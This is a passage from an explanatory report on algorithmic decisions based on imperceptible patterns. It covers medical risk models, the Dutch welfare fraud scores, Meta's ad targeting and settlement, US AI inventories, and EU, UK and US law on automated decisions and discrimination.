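The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags), its specificity (the share of healthy people it doesn't flag) and how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In earlier testing, the Taiwanese inpatient model had a sensitivity of 72.4% and a specificity of 89.1%. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have a low ejection fraction that nobody has diagnosed. That is realistic, because doctors in the two trials diagnosed it in between 1.1% and 2.1% of patients and probably missed some cases. The model flags 145 of the 200 sick patients and 1,068 of the 9,800 healthy ones, so

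PPV = 145 / (145 + 1,068) ≈ 12%

A doctor can tell a flagged patient that she is about six times as likely as the average patient to have the condition, that most flagged patients don't have it, and that an echocardiogram will show much more clearly whether she does. The doctor can't tell her which part of the trace raised her score, and can't promise an unflagged patient that she doesn't have the condition, because 55 of the 8,787 unflagged patients do. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, a patient flagged by the same tool would have a 42% chance of having it.

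Published predictive values can be calculated over different groups of patients, which makes them hard to compare. Tsai and colleagues report 34.2% in Taiwan, which is 79 of the 231 flagged patients whom doctors chose to scan. As a share of all 629 flagged patients, the figure is 12.6%, though it would be higher if some of the unscanned patients also had the condition. Ahmed and colleagues list the 34.2% alongside 19.5% for EAGLE, but the EAGLE figure is a share of all flagged patients. On that basis, the Taiwanese figure is lower.

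A false alarm may still indicate a higher risk of later disease. In the 2019 study by Attia and colleagues, people the model flagged despite a normal scan later developed a weak heart at about four times the rate of people it did not flag. The model may have detected an early stage of the disease, or another illness that leads to it.

These models are much easier to challenge than most systems that use imperceptible patterns, because an echocardiogram can check their results. The ECG pattern only helps to decide who gets a scan, and the scan measures the heart without using the model. But about half of the patients flagged in EAGLE did not have a scan within the trial period, so a flag does not guarantee that anyone will check it.

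### Five-year cancer risk from a normal mammogram

Clairity Breast estimates a woman's chance of being diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. It uses only her screening mammogram, which may look normal to the radiologist. In an announcement that Applied Radiology published as *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), the company claims that the software finds patterns that "may not be visible to the human eye". A test in which radiologists looked for the patterns and failed to find them would be stronger evidence.

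The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorised the software on 30 May under the name Allix5. Radiologists have to finish their own reading before they consider the score, and doctors may not base a decision on the score alone. The order also sets conditions for this whole type of device. The manufacturer has to:

- test it on representative patients whose data played no part in its development;
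- show that it separates women who develop cancer from those who don't, and that its percentages are calibrated, so that they match what happens;
- report results by hospital, demographic group and type of machine;
- show that the score stays consistent across equipment settings and positions of the patient.

The FDA asks for a technical description of the algorithm but not for an explanation of what it detects in the breast. It also doesn't require a trial comparing women who receive scores with women who don't, so a device could meet the FDA's conditions without evidence that its scores save lives.

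Developers can test a breast cancer risk model on old mammograms because they already know which women developed cancer. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has given its first patient a score. Researchers cannot fully compare scores from routine use with five-year outcomes before the middle of 2030.

No second test can confirm a five-year risk score the way an echocardiogram confirms a flagged ECG. Another scan might find a tumour that is already there, but a clear scan would not disprove the risk. A woman who is given a risk of 3% and then develops cancer can't show that the score was wrong, because a 3% risk still allows for cancer. She could ask how well the scores were calibrated for women like her on the machine that took her mammogram.

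### From the average to the next patient

A trial can justify a hospital's policy of using a model without showing that any particular output was right. Nobody can tell which patients Lin's alerts saved, and the extra care may have harmed some patients even if it helped a greater number.

A good average result can also hide a group for whom the model works badly, perhaps because it responds to a signal such as race in X-rays. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the patients in Lin's trial, or about 400 in each arm. At the trial's overall rates, about 14 of these patients would die in the arm with alerts and 17 in the arm without. Chance often shifts such a difference by five or six deaths, so the trial could not show whether the alerts helped or harmed that minority.

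Results can also vary with the patients and equipment. Ahmed and colleagues note that the model in the Nigerian trial performed differently in young pregnant women. The FDA's authorisation of Clairity Breast covers images from only two of Hologic's mammography systems. At a new hospital, a model may still rank patients correctly but give percentages that are too high or too low. Developers can correct this by recalibrating the model on local data.

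The FDA therefore requires makers of breast-cancer risk software to monitor its performance after approval, look for the causes of any change and keep users informed. Hospitals can notice some changes quickly, without waiting five years. For example, if the share of high scores suddenly doubles after a new machine arrives, something is probably wrong. Monitoring by demographic group could also gradually collect enough cases to reveal a problem too small for a trial to detect.

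Missed cases are harder to count. If doctors mainly scan flagged patients, the records will contain few of the sick patients the model missed, so a hospital would also have to scan a random sample of unflagged patients.

The more patients a model's alerts save, the less accurate the model will seem. If an alert prompts treatment that saves a patient's life, the records will show a prediction of high risk and a patient who survived, which looks like a false alarm. A hospital could measure the alerts' effect by continuing to withhold some at random, but those warnings may save lives.

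## Investigations of welfare, advertising and government systems

Rotterdam used an algorithm to score its welfare recipients for fraud risk from 2017 to 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) reports that Rotterdam's Court of Audit criticised the city for not checking whether its algorithms did better than the human methods they replaced. Without such checks, outsiders have to find out for themselves how well a system works, and what they can learn depends on whether they get the model, its results or only an entry in a public register.

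### Rotterdam's fraud score

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED analysed the Rotterdam system in detail. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes a model with 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which was trained on data from 12,707 past investigations.

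The model is a gradient boosting machine made of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data and produces a number. The training program builds the trees one after another, so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the 500 numbers and scales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of its roughly 30,000 recipients because of their scores.

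A person can read any one of these questions but cannot keep track of as many as 4,500 at once, and the effect of one answer depends on the others. Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old whom the model had selected in 2021, entered her details into the journalists' reconstruction. Changing the gender from male to female raised her score from a little over 0.4 to 0.51. Across everyone in the training data, the same change raised the average score by only about 0.02.

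The system in this case was therefore complex, and for years also secret, but it hardly depended on patterns people cannot perceive. Ceelie could check every fact about herself, including the divorce that raised her score further. The closest thing to an unreadable input was a language code of 0, which reflected poor record-keeping. Many recipients had this code, and the city admitted it did not understand what it meant.

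The reporters spent nearly two years obtaining the material through records requests and negotiation. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over the code and the trained model. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the charts' source code contained the real records, without names. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities disclose less than Rotterdam.

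Because they had the model and the records, Braun and colleagues could run two tests. They first compared the scores of existing groups, such as parents and non-parents. Parents were overrepresented in the top tenth of scores by a factor of almost 1.7. The team then scored two copies of the data that differed in only one respect, such as whether everyone or nobody was a parent. When they made everyone a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other characteristics that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

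Language had a stronger effect. People were 2.2 times as likely to reach the top tenth when every language variable was set to poor Dutch as when every one was set to good Dutch. Combining several traits widened the gap further, and the model flagged an invented migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. Some of these invented people may combine traits that rarely occur together in reality.

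The city withheld the outcome of each past investigation, so the team could not test whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. The city's evaluation found that the model was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks had found irregularities in about 21% of recipients. If the two figures are comparable, investigators would have found irregularities in about 32% of the people the model selected and nothing in the other two-thirds or so. Age influenced the score more than any other input, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

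### What a person under suspicion could find out

Government-backed auditors found in 2021 that people in Rotterdam could not tell whether the algorithm had selected them. The director of the city's income department told the journalists that human consultants always assessed the people the algorithm flagged and decided about their benefits. Such a review can stop a wrongful penalty, but by then the person has already been investigated. Ceelie's investigation lasted more than five months and found no wrongdoing.

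A man whom the journalists call Oran fought the city in court from 2018 to 2021 because it wanted to withhold €6,000 over a monthly loan from a relative. He asked for his risk scores and received them five months later. They placed him among the 15% of recipients with the highest scores, partly because of his postcode and a history of depression. But the files also showed that the city had selected him as part of a check on single men, not because of the algorithm. He won his second appeal and got the money back.

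His case shows why people need to know how an organisation selected them as well as what a model calculated. Without the files, he might have contested a score that had nothing to do with the investigation. The penalty depended on the loan, and he could produce documents about that.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair version

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes it as an "explainable boosting machine" with 15 inputs. This type of model adds up a contribution from each input, so staff can see how much each one raised or lowered a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

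The city released the code and documentation at once when the reporters asked. Privacy law prevented it from handing over applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, which the city ran before returning the totals. The journalists had to trust that the numbers were genuine. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. In return, the team got what Rotterdam had refused, which was a count of right and wrong flags for each group. The first model produced these rates:

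| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the reverse. Both results can occur together because the city's staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data worth investigating, but only about 47% of the Dutch ones. When such rates differ, making one measure equal for both groups generally leaves another unequal. The staff's judgements may also be biased, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

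Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, so that wrongful investigations would fall evenly on all groups. In training, it weighted past cases according to the applicant's nationality and the result of the investigation. On the test data, this removed most of the gap between nationalities but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Some of this could be chance. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the applicants, and half of all applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men, a difference that chance could produce. But the model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed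 scrutiny, so the city had little reason to continue.

According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a committee of benefit recipients and advocates called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city followed the committee's advice on details, such as leaving out age, but went ahead with the pilot. The city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

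The decision returned applicants to caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases. The city's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff, and omits the pilot's findings.

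### Audiences defined by resemblance

The systems in both cities used inputs that people had chosen and named. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run tools that produce something much closer to a cluster of people that nobody can describe. An advertiser gave the company a list of people, such as past customers, and a program found other users who resembled them. Facebook called the result a Lookalike Audience.

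A simple program for finding users who resemble an advertiser's customers would turn each user's activity into a representation, which is a list of numbers. It would then average the customers' lists and select the users whose lists are closest to that average. Nobody has to say what the selected users have in common. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) notes that Meta also uses such representations, built from its extensive data on users, when it decides who sees an advertisement. A user whom the program leaves out receives no decision to appeal and probably never learns that the advertisement existed.

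Facebook later offered a version called Special Ad Audience, which did not use gender as an input. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) tested whether this made a difference. The researchers used voter records to build source lists with known proportions of men, created both types of audience from each list, and targeted the same advertisement at both. Each type reproduced the gender balance of the source list.

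Suppose a platform has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the women but only 20% of the men follow a certain page. If a program selects the page's followers, 75% of its audience will be women. If the same percentages follow a second page, and following one page is unrelated to following the other within each sex, 90% of the users who follow both are women. A representation of a user can combine thousands of such traces, so removing the gender field hardly changes who is selected.

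### The housing case

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements. It alleged that Meta had let advertisers choose users by characteristics such as race and religion, that its lookalike tool considered those characteristics, and that its delivery program relied on them to decide who in the chosen audience saw an advertisement. The parties settled the same day, so no court decided whether the lookalike tool had discriminated. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, but denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022).

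Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing advertisements and to build a Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets covering the vast majority of housing advertisements. By the end of that year, the difference had to be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of those advertisements, and no more than 10% for estimated race in 81.0% of them. The consultancy Guidehouse would check the figures, and a court would oversee the agreement until 27 June 2026.

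The targets concern only results, so Meta could meet them without explaining, or even knowing, what its representations encoded about people. This makes the settlement a useful model for overseeing decisions based on imperceptible patterns, but it also makes the choice of what to count crucial.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the settlement counts how often Meta shows an advertisement, not how many different people see it, so showing it to one woman ten times counts as much as showing it to ten women. Meta could also meet the target by showing an advertisement to fewer men rather than more women. If 1,000 men and 600 women would have seen an advertisement for a flat, Meta could show it to 600 of each. In experiments with real advertisements, Meta's system reduced the differences in who saw them but raised the advertiser's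 cost for each person reached.

Race is harder to count than sex because Meta has to estimate it from a person's surname and neighbourhood. Suppose these estimates are right 80% of the time, two groups are equally large, and 60% of the people who see an advertisement belong to one of them. The estimates would put that group's share at 56%, because they would count some members of each group as members of the other, so a true departure of 10 points from an even split would appear as 6 points.

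### Measuring who receives the advertisements

Researchers outside Meta cannot read the delivery program, so they audit it by its outcomes. They buy advertisements, control who is eligible to see them and measure who does. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) varied one feature of an advertisement at a time to see how delivery changed, and used separate random audiences so that its advertisements did not compete with each other.

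Meta reports the sex and location of the people an ad reaches, but not their race. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) therefore took Black users from one set of regions and White users from another, so that location revealed race. It then swapped the regions and repeated the test. If 60% of the views in the first round and 56% in the second came from the regions with Black users, the average of 58% reflects race, and the two-point difference from that average in each round reflects the regions.

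Such audits also need the right baseline. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, auditors testing the Variance Reduction System uploaded a list with equal numbers of Black and White people, but 58% of delivery went to White users. They then uploaded each group separately and found that Meta had matched the two groups to user accounts at different rates. The eligible audience was therefore uneven from the start, which could explain what looked like a failure of the system.

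*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports that advertisers have to declare housing, credit and employment advertisements, which then go through Meta's system. Education is not on that list. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steered advertisements for for-profit colleges to Black users and those for public colleges to White users. The Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* reports that the court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2025. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, highlights that the court called the alleged conduct "archetypal" discrimination. The ruling allows the claims to go forward but does not establish that they are true.

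### Losing questions by changing a label

Public registers could spare investigators some of this work if they recorded how agencies supervise their systems. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three editions of the list in which US agencies describe their uses of AI. The list grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Entries had no permanent identification numbers, so the researchers matched them by title and description and found 1,332 uses in both the 2024 and 2025 editions.

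How an agency labels an AI use determines what it has to report about it. In 2025, agencies had to report on testing, monitoring, operator training and appeals only for deployed uses they labelled "high-impact". Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had called rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, they labelled 228 high-impact in 2025, which left 44 exempt from these questions. They labelled 16 of the 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason, and the other 28 not high-impact, which does not. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of those 28.

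Written reasons were often uninformative. The Department of Justice gave the same sentence as its reason for all 32 of its uses in the "presumed" category. The department also listed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, twice in 2025. The Bureau of Prisons did not label it high-impact, but another office in the department did.

Labels also changed in the other direction. Of 1,045 matched uses that had been neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, 143 were not labelled "not high-impact" in 2025. Only 110 entries in the whole list were in the "presumed" category, and 16 of those had been rights-impacting or safety-impacting, so at most 94 of the 143 could be in that category. Unless agencies left some labels blank, at least 49 became high-impact, and agencies had to answer more questions about them. The new labels therefore did not weaken reporting in every case, but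 they made it depend on decisions that agencies seldom had to explain.

The 2025 edition also dropped the question of whether a system could act without direct human involvement. Agencies had established operator training for 18.1% of the uses for which they had to report on it. The 2025 edition kept the question about appeals, but the Department of Homeland Security changed its answer for its Hurricane Score, which informs the supervision of individuals. In 2024 the department described an established process for contesting the score's results. In 2025 it answered that the law precluded an appeal, without explaining the change.

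Das and colleagues studied agencies' written answers, which may not reflect what the agencies did. An agency may provide good training but leave the answer blank, or describe a procedure that nobody follows. After an April 2026 deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the missing risk answers for most uses and moved the remaining uses into categories that did not require them.

### Access, outcomes and power

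Access to a model was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting it changed. The Rotterdam reporters could trace how each input affected a score, but the city had paused the system in 2021, two years before they published. The Pulitzer Center article on Amsterdam wrongly credits their investigation with forcing the suspension. The Court of Audit's report and the city's own tests are more likely reasons. The public has never seen Meta's delivery program, but the government got it changed because it could sue and a court could enforce the agreement.

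Outcome data mattered more for establishing harm. Without them, Rotterdam's critics could prove that the system scored groups differently, but not that it made more mistakes about some groups than others. Amsterdam had the data and an official with the authority to act on them, and it stopped its system within months. Publicity sometimes substitutes for formal powers. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found Dutch municipalities still using a fraud scorecard that had officially ended in 2020. After reporters contacted them, four promised to stop.

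Amsterdam and Rotterdam were unusually open about their systems, so their cases can't show whether systems elsewhere are better or worse. Amsterdam was open partly because it had taken care to build a fair model, and Rotterdam was the only city of dozens to release so much. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias.

Outcome audits also find only the disparities that someone thinks to measure. Suppose a delivery program rarely shows housing advertisements to people who work at night, because it has learned that they respond late. A comparison by race and sex could show no disparity, and there is no list of night workers to use for another comparison. An auditor with access to individual records could cluster the people who missed the advertisements, but those clusters might not be stable. The people in them would have no reason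 to suspect that they belonged to a group.

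## What laws and courts require

People who are never shown a housing advertisement see no decision they could dispute, but people who are refused a loan or a phone contract do, and in Europe and the United States they often have a legal right to learn why. Legislators designed these rights with points-based scoring, paper files and human prejudice in mind. When nobody can perceive the feature that decided the outcome, the company's obligations to the person depend on how each rule is worded.

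### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

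Companies could try to avoid these duties by splitting the decision process between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay and passed the scores to banks. When an applicant asked how it had calculated a score, SCHUFA replied that the bank made the decision. The bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

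Whether Article 22 applies depends on how much weight people give the score. A radiologist who finds her own evidence in a scan and treats the model's score as one clue among several is probably making the decision herself. If she cannot see anything in the scan that might explain the score, she has little basis for rejecting it, and the hospital would find it harder to argue that a human decided. Article 22 may therefore cover more decisions when models use patterns people cannot perceive.

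Article 22 sets stricter limits on sensitive data, such as data on health or racial origin, which a solely automated decision may use only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. That rule is hard to apply to a model that may have learned to detect race from images without anyone's knowledge. Glocker and colleagues' tests showed that even evidence that a model encodes race would not prove that a decision was based on it.

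### What a credit agency had to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered how much a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

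Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that the agency had to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check whether the stated rule was the real one. Such a list would let her compare many cases, which can expose a false explanation, as in Le Merrer and Trédan's nightclub example.

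The CJEU instead requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, even when they are complex. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not concise and intelligible enough. The woman must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the Viennese court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the score it showed her differed from the one behind the refusal.

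Austrian law generally denied people access to such information if it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU rejected that blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This procedure does not address the problem of patterns that people cannot perceive.

The judgment leaves room for two views of what a company must say about an imperceptible feature. Suppose a hospital lets a model decide which patients get an urgent appointment. It tells a woman that it used only her chest X-ray, which a network trained on 200,000 labelled X-rays scored at 0.3. Patients need a score above 0.5 to get an urgent appointment. On one view, this explanation is enough because it describes the procedure truthfully and intelligibly. On the other, the hospital must also explain why her X-ray scored 0.3 and another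 patient's 0.7, because the CJEU bases the right to an explanation on people's need to contest decisions and considers the right to contest incomplete if they cannot first understand the reasons.

The wording of the ruling supports the hospital's position, but the patient has the stronger argument from its purpose. A company would take a risk by relying on the wording alone, because the CJEU has already refused to accept complexity as an excuse. However, the case concerned factors such as date of birth, address and sex, so the judges could assume that an intelligible reason existed and did not have to decide what happens when there is none.

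Other parts of Article 15 work just as well when people cannot perceive the pattern. The patient can obtain her personal data, including the score, and check that the hospital scored the right scan.

### Proposed changes in Brussels and new rules in Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

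The change then seems to have lost support among the member states. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have removed the change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to Article 22 among the GDPR changes, which suggests that the governments left the article alone. Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until the Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

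The United Kingdom has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection rules took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means alone. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, so the change helps lenders more than hospitals.

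The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". A reviewer's involvement may not count as meaningful if she looks at a scan, sees nothing relevant and confirms the model's result. It would be easier to defend if she also weighed a blood test that the model never received.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used for credit scoring, hiring and welfare. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Council gave final approval to a postponement on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 report on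 the amendment.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for "deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The maker must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups. It must also provide information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". If a model uses a pattern people cannot perceive, its maker could meet most of these requirements by testing the model well and reporting the results honestly.

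Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. A doctor can correctly interpret an ECG alert as a 12% chance of a weak heart without knowing which part of the trace caused it. Without other evidence, she would find it harder to override the alert sensibly, as the experiments with overseers suggest. A hospital could help to satisfy Article 14 by making sure she has such evidence.

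Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives a right to the affected person. She may ask the deployer to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank can describe the system's role without knowing what the model detected, but the main elements are harder to explain. If an unexplained score decided the application, the bank could name the score as the main element, but the applicant would learn little more than that she was refused because of a score.

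The right in Article 86 applies only to Annex III systems, and only if no other EU law already provides it. Patients will therefore often be unable to use it against diagnostic software, which the EU mostly regulates as a medical device. The right could matter most where a human made the final decision with a model's help, because Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR focus on solely automated decisions. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so people may be unable to rely on it before those duties apply.

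### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender must disclose the actual reason for denying credit, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to her creditworthiness. For example, a lender that turns her down because of the age of her car must tell her so, but doesn't have to explain why an old car counts against her. American credit law thus accepts an unintuitive reason, as long as it is specific and true.

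In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied this duty to complex models in Circular 2022-03. Lenders cannot defend a failure to identify their specific reasons by saying that their model is too opaque. The bureau added that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanations must be able to check that the explanations are accurate, which may be impossible with some models. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form. If a model counted what an applicant bought or where she shopped against her, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

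Both circulars are guidance and do not bind lenders by themselves. The bureau has since moved away from guidance in general, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

A lender using a model built from many weak signals could formally comply with this duty but defeat its purpose. Suppose the invented clinic with 1,000 measurements were a lender that refuses everyone in group B. One method in the commentary is to name the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who just qualified, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. For an average member of group B, the four worst values would account for about 12 of the 50 points by which she missed the cut-off. Naming them would be accurate, since they would be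 her largest factors, but correcting all four would not get her the loan.

If the model uses numbers from a representation, even the largest factor may have no name. "The 317th number was too high" is specific and may be true, but an applicant could not act on it. Lenders have seldom faced this problem because, as Selbst and Barocas observed, credit models mostly use features that experts have chosen. A lender that switched to raw recordings of how people speak or type would face it immediately.

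### Discrimination without a familiar group

Discrimination law generally concerns how decisions treat particular groups. EU law prohibits both direct discrimination, which is treating people worse on a protected ground such as sex or ethnicity, and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A claimant may therefore be able to challenge the use of an imperceptible proxy for race by comparing results across racial groups, without identifying the proxy.

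But she needs results for the whole system. Suppose a lender with equal numbers of male and female applicants refuses 20 clusters of people, each containing 15 women and 10 men. Chance could easily explain the difference in any one cluster. Together, the clusters contain 300 women and 200 men, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. A lender that divides people into many mixed groups can hide a disadvantage that would be obvious in the total.

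*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) examines what happens when an algorithm places people in a group that does not correspond to any the law protects. Wachter distinguishes two kinds of such groups. In the first, people share a trait that anyone can understand, such as owning a dog or playing video games. The second kind is "incomprehensible", either because the traits mean nothing to people, like single pixels or mouse movements, or because people cannot understand the rule that divides them. In her example of such a rule, a program sorts social media users by how often they use certain words, and people understand the words but not the boundaries between the groups.

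Many of her incomprehensible groups are based on traits that people can perceive. A person can look up their browsing history, for instance, even if they can't see why it matters. Groups based on imperceptible patterns are the extreme case, because their members cannot check for themselves whether they have the trait.

European judges are unlikely to add either kind of group to the protected grounds. Wachter points to judgments in which the CJEU refused to treat obesity or chronic sickness as a new ground. In another case, a pension scheme paid benefits to a surviving partner only if the couple had married or formed a civil partnership before the member turned 60. A gay man could not meet this condition because the law had not allowed him to marry or form a civil partnership in time. The court refused to recognise a combined ground of age and sexual orientation, so it is very unlikely to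 protect people who share a pattern of pixels.

### Why the usual justifications do not fit

Wachter next considers whether the ideas behind discrimination law could justify protecting these groups. Legal scholars disagree about what makes a ground worth protecting, and she sorts their answers into four types.

The law tends to protect traits that people cannot change, such as ethnicity, and fundamental choices, such as religion, but owning a dog is neither. Scholars often object to sex or race as a criterion because it has nothing to do with merit, but a program that searches for correlations can make almost anything look relevant. If liking the colour green predicted repayment, for example, a lender could call it relevant.

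A third family is based on historical oppression and stigma. Dog owners have suffered neither, and stigma can hardly attach to a trait that nobody knows a person has. Some scholars would also protect new groups that suffer lasting disadvantage in several areas of life, which could one day include video gamers. But algorithmic groups may exist only briefly and for one purpose. The last family requires that a group be socially salient, meaning that membership affects how people deal with each other, but society has no word for people who share a pattern of clicks.

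Theories of why discrimination is wrong are also hard to apply to groups defined by algorithms. Philosophers variously argue that discrimination is wrong because it demeans people, disrespects them or treats them as inferior, but a bank that uses an odd correlation may have no opinion about the people it affects. According to many theories, the aim of discrimination law is to close the gap between a disadvantaged group and a favoured one, but algorithmic groups may shift too often for anyone to say who the favoured group is.

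The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, a counterexample that Wachter takes from the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information. It protects people with a particular genetic risk even though they have not usually formed a recognised social group and nobody can see the risk by looking at them. Legislators could protect them because "genetic information" has a name and laboratories can test for it, which is not true of the unexplained racial signal in X-rays.

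### Artificial immutability

Wachter argues that algorithmic groups suffer the harm that discrimination law exists to prevent. Scholars of different schools agree that the law should protect people's access to basic goods, such as education, work and housing, and their freedom to plan their lives. A criterion that people cannot understand or influence can block that access as effectively as prejudice does. Her examples include Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A, and lenders that considered how fast an applicant scrolled through a website.

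She proposes four marks of a good decision criterion:

- It is stable, so that people can plan around it.
- It is transparent, so that they know what counts.
- It is empirically coherent, which means that it has a proven or at least an intuitive connection to the decision.
- It is normatively and ethically acceptable, which includes complying with the law.

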